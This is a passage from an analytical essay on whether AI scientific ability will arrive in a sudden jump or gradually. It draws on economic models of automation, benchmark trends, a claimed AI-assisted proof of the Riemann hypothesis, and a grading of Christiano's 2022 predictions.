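The more independent the subproblems are, the more the ups and downs cancel out. Suppose researchers have a 10 per cent chance of solving each subproblem in the first year, so they solve 10 per cent of them on average. The table shows how far the share they actually solve typically differs from that average (one standard deviation), in percentage points.

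| Correlation between any two subproblems | With 100 subproblems | With 10,000 subproblems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 21 | 21 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 |

Dividing the effort into more subproblems makes progress very smooth if they are independent, but hardly smooths it if they have a correlation of only 0.1. The typical deviation then stays almost as large as the average gain. Shah and colleagues expect progress on different subproblems to be "at least partially decorrelated", which is probably true but still allows for large swings.

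Shah and colleagues' evidence from existing AI is more direct. They cite Gadre and colleagues, who predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point from models trained with a twentieth of the computing power. Ruan and colleagues analysed eight benchmarks and found that the main factor behind the scores rose smoothly with computing power over a 100,000-fold range. On individual tasks, Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90 per cent correct in one step. In both of the cases they describe, computing power increased about tenfold or more.

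Past scores have been smooth, which is good evidence that scaling similar models further will not produce a general jump. It is weaker evidence about whether adding a component that every model so far has lacked would produce one, because past scores could look just as smooth whether or not such a component exists.

### Are thresholds elsewhere a fair comparison?

Shah and colleagues find threshold effects the most compelling argument for jumps, but still expect them to have little effect because they have rarely caused jumps in other fields. Their example from AI is chain-of-thought prompting, where a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. This does better than answering directly only in models above a certain size, but its average results across tasks improve smoothly as models grow.

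Other fields are a poor guide to AI if AI's thresholds are more closely connected than theirs. A ship that can cross the Atlantic doesn't advance medicine, so we can infer little from isolated thresholds like that one about what happens when many thresholds depend on the same thing.

Some older technologies did share a component. The steam engine served mines, mills, ships and railways. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water from a mine in 1712, steam was driving cotton mills by the 1780s, and the railway between Liverpool and Manchester opened in 1830. The engine had to improve, and each use also required its own machinery. This resembles the case where the shared component arrives early but the AI is delayed until everything else it needs is ready.

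A new AI method could spread much faster, because developers can copy software at almost no cost and much of the equipment for science already exists. But some fields are closer than others to meeting the other requirements. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) suggest that AI could become superhuman in narrow areas such as mathematics long before it becomes superhuman in general.

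The record of other technologies should still affect the estimate. Someone might think there is a 20 per cent chance that most of AI's missing scientific abilities share one component, and a 60 per cent chance of a large jump if they do. If they don't, Sempere's rough figure of 10 per cent for an ordinary technology might apply. The overall probability of a large jump is then 20 per cent, double the historical figure but still low. The history of ships and telegraphs is little help in estimating the chance of a shared component, which has to come from evidence about AI.

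### When every part is necessary

Unsolved subproblems can hold back progress for years, and solving the last one can then release all of that progress. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) gives a simple model of work in which every part matters. Kremer named it after the O-rings, the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger even though its thousands of other components were not at fault.

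In the model, each task has a quality *q*, the share of the product's maximum value that remains after someone has done that task. The value of the finished product is proportional to all the qualities multiplied together:

value = maximum value × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

Learning the last task in a research project greatly increases the project's value only if the AI already does the other tasks well. Suppose that a project has ten tasks and that its value is the product of the quality of each. An AI that does nine of them at a quality of 95 per cent but cannot do the tenth at all produces nothing of value. If it learns to do the tenth equally well, the project's value rises to 60 per cent of its maximum. If the other nine qualities were only 50 per cent, the same improvement would raise the value from nothing to about 0.2 per cent.

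Kremer assumes that several poor workers cannot replace one good one. Under that assumption, running a thousand copies of an AI that can't choose a worthwhile problem would not make up for the missing skill.

In his model, firms whose workers do the other tasks well gain the most from a skilled worker in the remaining one, so they offer the highest pay. Similarly, an AI developer whose system lacked only one ability would have a strong incentive to concentrate on it. That ability could then arrive sooner, when fewer of the others were ready, which would make the jump smaller.

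People can also do the task the AI hasn't learned. If a scientist does the tenth task at 95 per cent quality, the project is already worth 60 per cent of its maximum before the AI learns that task. Once the AI learns it, the result is no better, but the scientist no longer has to spend time on it. The jump is then in the speed and cost of research, not in what research can achieve.

Even this saving may come in steps. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, extend Kremer's model to a worker who can hand some tasks to machines and spend more time on the others. They find that automating several tasks together can be best, even if the machines improve smoothly. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model work in which AI can carry out several neighbouring steps in a chain, and they also find that improvements in AI bring uneven gains.

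For example, suppose a job has seven one-hour steps, and a person must spend an hour checking each unbroken run of AI work. If the AI can do every step except the fourth, the person spends one hour doing that step and two hours checking the runs before and after it. If the AI learns the fourth step too, its work becomes a single run that takes one hour to check, so this one added ability cuts the person's work from three hours to one.

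### How much faster research could become

If AI does a share *f* of the work in negligible time and people do the rest at their old pace, a 100-day project takes 100 × (1 − *f*) days. The speed-up is 1/(1 − *f*), which is 2 when AI does 50 per cent of the work, 10 at 90 per cent and 100 at 99 per cent. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) presents this as a case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. Adding more AI agents to the project does not raise the limit.

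The formula produces a late acceleration even if no thresholds coincide. Suppose that each of the 100 abilities covers 1 per cent of the work and that they arrive evenly over ten years. Research is twice as fast after five years, five times as fast after eight and ten times as fast after nine. During the tenth year, the speed-up passes 100.

A shared component can also cause a real jump. If it takes the AI from 12 abilities to 92, the speed-up rises from 1.1 to 12.5 at once. But each of the remaining eight abilities then has a large effect too, because the speed-up doubles to 25 with 96 abilities and doubles again to 50 with 98.

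The share *f* has to be a share of a project's time, and impressive statistics about AI often measure something else. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI systems wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code in May 2026. If writing code took 30 per cent of a project's time and AI did 80 per cent of it instantly, the project would go only about 1.3 times as fast. Time spent waiting for an experiment also counts as time AI has not removed, and Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more.

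The formula also assumes that extra work on one task can never make up for less work on another. In real research it sometimes can, as when a team runs many cheap simulations and needs fewer expensive experiments. Tadepalli allows for this with an elasticity of substitution, which is 0 if tasks cannot replace one another and rises as replacement gets easier. Tadepalli uses a value of 0.61 for AI research, at which the model gives the following multiples of the output people could produce alone.

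| Share of tasks AI can do | No substitution, unlimited AI labour | Some substitution, unlimited AI labour | Some substitution, AI labour 100 times that of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 370 | 68 |
| 99% | 100 | 130,000 | 101 |

Substitution makes the possible gains much larger. But if the supply of AI labour is limited, most of the gain comes before the last few tasks, and going from 90 to 99 per cent of tasks automated raises output by only about half. A jump from the last missing ability therefore also depends on having enough computing power to use it.

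Several economists expect the last human tasks to disappear slowly. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that faster economic growth requires AI to take over the vast majority of "weak links", such as deciding which hypothesis to test, and that this delays the large gains. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that in key parts of the American economy, machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. The tasks people still do therefore increasingly limit the gains from faster machines, unless machines take over those tasks too.

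Cost can also keep people doing part of the work. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), which applies its model to computer vision, finds that going from partial to full automation can cost orders of magnitude more than partial automation. Firms may therefore do best to leave a small part of the work to people permanently. This may not hold for research, where a small amount of human work can delay the whole project, so automating it could be worth far more.

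*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which data from completed work helps to automate more of it. Even when AI eventually does everything, the human share of tasks shrinks slowly in the long run, following a power law. If it fell in proportion to 1/*t*, for instance, people would do 10 per cent of tasks after ten years and 5 per cent after twenty. The limit on the speed-up would then rise steadily from 10 to 20 over that decade. In the shorter run, the pattern depends on how much the data from one task helps to automate others. Strong links between tasks could provide the shared cause that the threshold argument requires.

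Nobody knows which parts of research will be automated last. Chan and colleagues report a lack of data on which tasks will stay hard to automate and how strongly they will limit progress. They cite a model in which AI progress could still accelerate explosively if automation advances quickly enough in both software and hardware. This acceleration depends on feedback through AI research and doesn't require AI to gain many scientific abilities at once.

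### A new kind of AI

In 2025 Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn as the brain does, argued that one undiscovered method could supply the missing component. He doesn't think large language models will ever become AGI, however much developers improve them, and he expects a different kind of AI to do so. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. The human cortex, the outer part of the brain, is more or less one learning system, built from about 100 million similar units. The design of the whole brain has to be simple enough to fit in our genome.
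2. That one design allowed people to invent farming, science and computers, with little evolution since our ancestors split from the chimpanzees'. A fairly simple method of general learning therefore exists.
3. Nobody has found it. Scientists have dozens of conflicting theories of the cortex, and simulations based on them can do very little.
4. Once someone makes the method work well enough to do useful intellectual work, superintelligence will require little more research. Language models get much of their ability by imitating human text, but this kind of AI would have to work things out for itself. Anything that could stop it from surpassing people would probably have stopped it from becoming useful in the first place.

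Byrnes guesses that the final stage, which starts when the method still seems irrelevant to AGI and ends with superintelligence, would take two years at most and perhaps almost no time. This guess does not rely on recursive self-improvement, though he thinks that could shorten the stage further. In the example of the 100 abilities, his method would arrive when computers, written knowledge and laboratories are already in place, so the jump would be close to the largest possible.

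One objection is that, with so much money at stake, somebody would already have found a much better method. Byrnes accepts that technologies with extreme profit potential rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have happened many years earlier. He offers wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions, but far fewer people were looking for those than are looking for better AI. His comparison with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, is more persuasive. The prospect of a million-dollar prize and lasting fame has not produced an accepted proof, and the eventual proof might still be simple. This shows that a simple idea can stay hidden despite strong incentives, but it doesn't show that one exists for AI.

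Christiano's earlier argument about worse versions suggests a different reply, that an AI could be useful while it still lacked some human abilities because it would be fast and easy to copy. Developers could then remove its weaknesses gradually. Byrnes answers that a gradual takeoff requires a weakness that is slow to fix but doesn't stop the AI from doing impressive work, and he can't think of one. His failure to think of one is limited evidence that none exists, since developers may discover such a weakness only when they reach it.

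Other critics doubt that the brain is simple. Byrnes guesses that human-level AI could be trained and run on something like one gaming chip. One critic replied that the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. At one byte each, they would take up 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of such a chip. The comparison is rough, because a connection may not correspond to a byte. If the critic is right, the new AI would need far more hardware and would spread more slowly, but the missing method could still exist.

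Shah and colleagues know of no alternative that comes close to competing with present methods. However, they accept that the record of other technologies may not apply to a large enough change of approach, and that such a change would require them to rethink their safety plan. They therefore disagree with Byrnes mainly about whether present methods can lead to AGI, and much less about whether a completely new method could cause a jump.

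According to Chan and colleagues, the best language models in 2023 could complete AI research tasks that take human experts seconds, and the best now complete tasks that take experts hours or days. This makes a low ceiling less likely, but Byrnes sets a much higher standard, asking whether AI could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help.

The more abilities language models gain before a new kind of AI appears, the fewer the new AI can add. If language models already had 90 of the 100 abilities, it could add only ten. But until then, research by people and language models together would be limited to about ten times its old speed, and those last ten abilities would remove the limit.

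## What AI systems have done in science so far

How much a jump could add depends on what AI systems can already do. By September 2026 they could solve nearly every problem on one of the hardest mathematics tests. In November a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The broadest measure of AI ability kept rising at close to its rate of the previous two years.

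### The broad trend

Epoch AI tracks the record score on its Capabilities Index and fits separate trends for models with and without reasoning. Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before they answer, and OpenAI released the first one in September 2024. The record has risen by about 14 points a year among reasoning models, while it rose by about 6 points a year among non-reasoning models.

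There was a small jump as well as a change of slope. On the day the first reasoning models came out, the new trend line stood at 137.3 and the old one at about 132.6. The difference equals roughly nine months of progress at the old rate, whereas AI Impacts requires ten years for even a moderate discontinuity.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and compared how well each curve predicted later results. On three measures, the best fit was two straight lines with a one-off jump between them, the second line two to three times as steep as the first. Several curves that keep accelerating did almost as well, so the data don't show whether progress has settled at a new steady rate.

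The fourth measure showed no speed-up. It uses programming tasks in which a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on training models for those conditions. The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Progress may therefore have accelerated much less in sciences where answers can't be checked quickly.

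The date of the change is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* put the acceleration in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. If that is right, reasoning models can't be the whole explanation. Epoch also points out that developers made several changes at about the same time, including more computing power for each answer and more reinforcement learning.

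Faster growth in the supply of chips probably doesn't explain the change. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the amount of AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. AI ability therefore improved faster while growth in this input slowed. This doesn't refute approximate continuity, which also counts data and research effort as inputs, but it shows that the assumption is hard to test without a way to combine the inputs.

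The latest record is slightly above the trend. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored 174, five points more than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The trend predicted about 168 for that date, with a 90 per cent range of 164 to 174. At the current rate of progress, Fable 5.2 was about five months early. Epoch had just changed its scoring method, but this moved strong models' scores by only about a point on average. Bogaart and colleagues mention the possibility that AI is speeding up its own development, but call the score "just one data point". By AI Impacts' measure, a moderate discontinuity would require a jump of about 140 points, nearly three times the difference between the scores of GPT-4 and Fable 5.2.

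OpenAI has proposed another way to track progress. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that the company published its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. Like other averages, it can hide sudden gains in individual skills.

### How one test can jump while the index climbs

Scores on individual tests have risen much more abruptly. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

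Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that the best score was 0.5 per cent when the test was released in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July and GPT-6 Astra 62.7 per cent in early September.

A steady rise in ability can produce a leap like the one on FrontierMath. Suppose all the problems on a test are about equally hard, and each extra index point multiplies a model's odds of solving one by 1.5. The index rises 14 points a year.

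| Months since the start | Model's ability relative to the test, in index points | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 below | 4% |
| 3.4 | 4 below | 16% |
| 6.9 | level | 50% |
| 10.3 | 4 above | 84% |
| 13.7 | 8 above | 96% |

The score rises from near zero to near the maximum in 14 months and hardly moves before or after, although ability rises at the same rate throughout. An index built from many tests of different difficulty rises smoothly because some of the tests are always in the middle of their rise.

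This explanation works less well for ARC-AGI-3. If its score followed the same pattern as the one in the example, the rise from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent would have required about 14 index points, or a year of progress, but it took less than six months. Either scores on that test are unusually sensitive to general ability, or models improved faster at this kind of task than at most others.

Changes in the tests also make the leaps harder to interpret. The first FrontierMath score came from 50 problems and the later one from a corrected set of 43, after Epoch had dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Some of the early scores may have been too low, because a correct solution gets no credit if the official answer is wrong. On ARC-AGI-3, the software around the model made a large difference. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software and, on the same day,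 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context.

Such leaps may not support the threshold argument, which predicts that AI will master the sciences together. A model will master a set of problems together if they are all about equally hard. But the open questions of biology and physics were not selected for equal difficulty or, like these problems, chosen to form a single test.

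### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers. The hypothesis is that all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. A proof would give much tighter bounds on how the primes are distributed.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that such claims appear every year and are almost always wrong. Instead of a conventional paper, Alpöge released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

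Others could therefore check the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified four things:

1. The hypothesis was stated correctly. The wording came from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, where experts had already examined it.
2. The code compiled without errors on dozens of people's machines.
3. The code proved that exact statement. Two independent tools compared the two.
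4. The proof was valid according to several independent checking programs. Two of these programs come with a formal proof, which relies on ordinary set theory, that they can't accept a false one.

Someone could still have hidden an assumption in the code. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland checked for hidden assumptions and found only Lean's three standard axioms, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and also found no errors. The Clay Mathematics Institute still requires publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years before it considers awarding its prize.

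By Alpöge's account, he chose the problem and steered the search, while Claude proposed and developed arguments. International Business Times UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he credits Claude with choosing the length of a chain of operations called theta lifts. Near the end, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me". He has an interest in his employer's product, but his admission that he does not understand all of the proof fits his account.

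The timeline includes something like a sudden advance. Serious work began on 6 October, and Alpöge tried several approaches over the next few weeks. On 15 November, combining existing methods produced the breakthrough. A day later, the proof also covered the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns a much wider family of functions. The timeline is a better record than a scientist's memory decades later, but it is still one participant's account.

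The way the proof came about also fits Weitzman's model of growth through new combinations of old ideas. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the collaboration produced more than 250,000 pages. If other famous problems can be solved with combinations that no person has had time to try, AI could solve many of them in quick succession.

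Byrnes had used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that might have a simple answer nobody had found despite strong incentives. The proof confirms that an answer can stay hidden for a very long time, but it gives less support to the idea that such answers are simple. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines. Someone who read 1,000 lines a day would need about 48 years for the original and would still need 11 weeks for the new version.

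A result this famous could set off a chain of discoveries, as described in the third premise. Many mathematicians had proved theorems on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis or its generalised form was true, and a proof establishes all of those theorems at once. However, people had already done that work, so it is weak evidence of how many new discoveries will follow. Mathematicians may have to understand the proof before they can make new discoveries from it. Hector Pasten, a mathematician quoted in International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, thinks that a correct and understood proof would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone".

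### Other results in mathematics and science

In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, using a model it had not released. In October it published 722 mathematical manuscripts from the same model. Many came with proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. OpenAI acknowledged that the manuscripts without Lean proofs might contain errors (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026). The Lean proofs therefore deserve much more confidence than the rest, provided that they state the right theorems.

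One manuscript gave a new region in which the zeta function has no zeros. The Riemann hypothesis is a far stronger claim of the same type, since it rules out nontrivial zeros everywhere off the critical line. Christiano would expect a weaker result of this kind to come first, and it did. But nothing suggests that Alpöge's proof grew out of OpenAI's. The new zero-free region is also far less useful than the full hypothesis, and that difference in value fits Yudkowsky's reply to Christiano.

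In early November, Linford (2026) reported in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* that a research system built on an unreleased Anthropic model had proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing by its third day of work. Google's AI also produced new proofs after the Riemann proof. Several companies thus reached this kind of ability within about three months of one another, which resembles the competitive industry Christiano described more than a lead by one small team.

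Evidence from experimental science is weaker. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. Researchers in Copenhagen gave *The New York Times* a different account in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). They said they had studied the system for four years and had shared their findings with Claude. By their account, people had chosen the subject and done much of the work before the AI became involved. Claude may still have contributed something valuable, but the case can't show that an AI could find such a system by itself.

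Most use of AI in biology is more routine. Bogaart and colleagues report that biologists now acknowledge language models in their papers almost as often as specialised tools such as AlphaFold. They use the models to read the literature, write and program. This can save a great deal of time, but people still do the experiments.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested a fuller range of research skills in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering. The papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. Repeating one case with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced a similar result. Two cases are a very small sample, and the original authors may have preferred their own approach, but they also knew the questions better than almost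 anyone.

The Riemann proof probably succeeded where this attempt failed because its steps could be checked and an expert chose the direction, not because it was easier. A proof is either valid or not, and a model can use Lean to find the steps that fail. No existing program can decide whether a machine-learning paper asks the right follow-up question or draws a sensible conclusion from a mixed result.

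This pattern partly matches a forecast made around the start of 2025. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* described a slow scenario, where AI keeps improving at well-defined tasks with clear answers but at little else, and a fast one, where the same training methods extend to messier work. In the slow scenario, problems that take people more than a few hours remain especially difficult for AI, and the Riemann proof is far beyond that. But success at messy research, the main sign of the fast scenario, has been much harder to find.

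None of these systems has opened a new field. People had already posed the Riemann hypothesis, the quantum conjecture and the machine-learning questions, and the Copenhagen group was already studying the enzyme system. A field may yet grow out of the ideas in the Riemann proof, if mathematicians develop shared questions and methods around them. AI would then have helped to found a field, much as Shor's algorithm contributed to quantum computing, but this would not show that an AI can recognise an important new question without help.

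The record also counts against the expectation that AI would become capable in all the sciences at about the same time, because it has advanced much further in mathematics than in laboratory science. Bensinger could answer that the systems haven't yet reached STEM-level AGI, since no amount of pure mathematics would meet his standard. That answer is consistent with what he wrote in 2023, but it leaves his prediction untested. The long gap is more what one would expect if checking results quickly and having good data matter as much as the mental abilities the sciences share.

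A December announcement might be an example of AI having a sudden effect outside research. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that three American government bodies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and computer security. Eight large technology companies joined the government in urging a rapid move to encryption that could withstand quantum computers. Mowshowitz was waiting for the situation to become clearer, and it is too early to credit AI with a discovery. If AI did find a way to break a widely used code, the world would have to react within weeks, because the mathematics could be used without first running experiments or building factories.

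### AI research on AI

Laboratories have begun to measure AI's share of their own research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude had led.

A steady improvement could cause this apparent jump, because the measure counts only work above a fixed level of independence. If Claude gradually became more independent on many tasks of similar difficulty, its work on a large share of them would pass that level within a few months, as with the problems in the FrontierMath example.

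Anthropic had not found a sustained doubling in its pace of progress, which is compatible with the 26 per cent figure. Even if that figure was a share of project time and Claude's part took no time at all, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The speedup would be smaller if the work Claude led was mostly quick to begin with, or if people spent time supervising it.

This may have changed by early November. Linford wrote that evaluators thought Anthropic's pace had doubled. What they measured matters a great deal, because a laboratory can write code or run experiments twice as fast without its models improving twice as fast. A doubling could also come partly from more staff and chips. Fable 5.2's high score two days later fits a faster pace but could easily be chance.

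In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set its priorities. According to *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026), over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

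Whether a leap still lies ahead is a question on which researchers themselves disagree. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from leading laboratories, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen described much the same path:

1. AI tools speed up researchers' work, especially programming, while people check the results.
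2. AI carries out parts of a project by itself while people set the direction.
3. AI runs complete cycles of research.

The researchers expected AI to move gradually through these stages but disagreed about what would happen after the last one. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at leading AI companies. One company researcher compared a self-improving AI to an event horizon because he couldn't see what lay beyond it. Their shared expectation of gradual progress therefore doesn't rule out a threshold at the end.

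The sample has limits. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, partly seeking those who had written about self-improving AI, and about one in seven took part. The interviews also took place before any of the 2026 results, when AI systems could, by the standards of the time, handle programming tasks of an hour or two.

Public scores may also mislead because companies may not release their best systems. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view, ten expected companies to keep AI that can do AI research for internal use, and only four expected them to release it. OpenAI's manuscripts and the quantum proof both came from unreleased models. If companies hold their best systems back for longer, internal progress could be smooth while the public sees a jump on the day of release. A company could also make a real jump internally while releasing a smooth series of weaker products.

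### Christiano's predictions of 2022

The record also partly tests Christiano's five-year predictions from the June 2022 exchange. The test is partial because the five years have some months left and several of the predictions depend on conditions that AI may not have met yet.

| Christiano's prediction | Record to December 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| AI that automates AI research will do programming and experiments much as people do, with many small steps and human oversight | Laboratories use agents for programming and research tasks, under supervision | Right so far |
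| Usefulness and impressiveness will generally improve continuously, along fairly smooth trends | The index has been smooth apart from a small jump and a steeper slope after 2024, while some single tests rose abruptly | Mostly right |
| Large laboratories will build the most powerful systems | Three large developers set every record in Epoch's series | Right |
| Single innovations will have modest effects, worth perhaps 2 to 10 times the computing power and not 100 times | The first reasoning models fit, but their longer-term effect is harder to judge | Probably right |
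| Most progress will come from larger models, better training signals, better designs and teams of models (50 per cent confidence) | Reasoning models and agents fit these categories fairly well | Probably right |
| When AI doubles the pace of AI research, similar systems will be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars a year elsewhere | A doubling has been reported at one company but is not well established | Condition not clearly met |
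| AI will surpass people at 15 to 60 per cent of tasks before it surpasses them at AI research | AI has not surpassed people at AI research as a whole | Condition not met |
| Takeoff will not happen over weeks or through a small team | Takeoff has not happened | Condition not met |

The prediction about single innovations can be checked roughly. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds 4.5 index points, so the first reasoning models' jump of 4.7 points was equivalent to about one doubling, at the bottom of Christiano's range. The gain then grew because the reasoning trend was steeper than the old one. By June 2026 it was about 18 points above where the old trend would have been, equivalent to four doublings, or a factor of 16, which is more than ten but well short of 100. This figure includes nearly two years of later improvements, so it overstates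 the original idea's contribution.

The evidence is clearest for large laboratories. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic set all 23 records in Epoch AI's two trends, and OpenAI and Anthropic set the two records since then. But their rivals are not far behind. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157 in July 2026, about equal to the record in February or March. In November, the three leading companies released new flagship models within ten days of one another, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

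Continuous improvement is the prediction most open to dispute. Christiano applied it to how impressive AI is as well as how useful it is, but few mathematicians in 2025 would have predicted from past progress that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would come a year later. His supporters can point to the rising test scores and the hundreds of lesser results that came first, though critics can reply that those signs became clear only a few months before the proof.

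Even if all of Christiano's predictions came true, that would be weaker evidence against the threshold argument than it seems. Soares did not offer competing predictions, because he had no precise expectations about the near term. He thought the important thresholds might still be ahead, and a smooth approach to them would not have surprised him much. If Christiano's view gave an 80 per cent chance of fairly smooth trends up to 2026 and Soares's view gave 60 per cent, someone who began undecided between them should put 57 per cent on Christiano's view after seeing such trends. Christiano said at the time that if Soares agreed with all of these predictions, Soares should not cite anything from the following five years as evidence for his own view over Christiano's.
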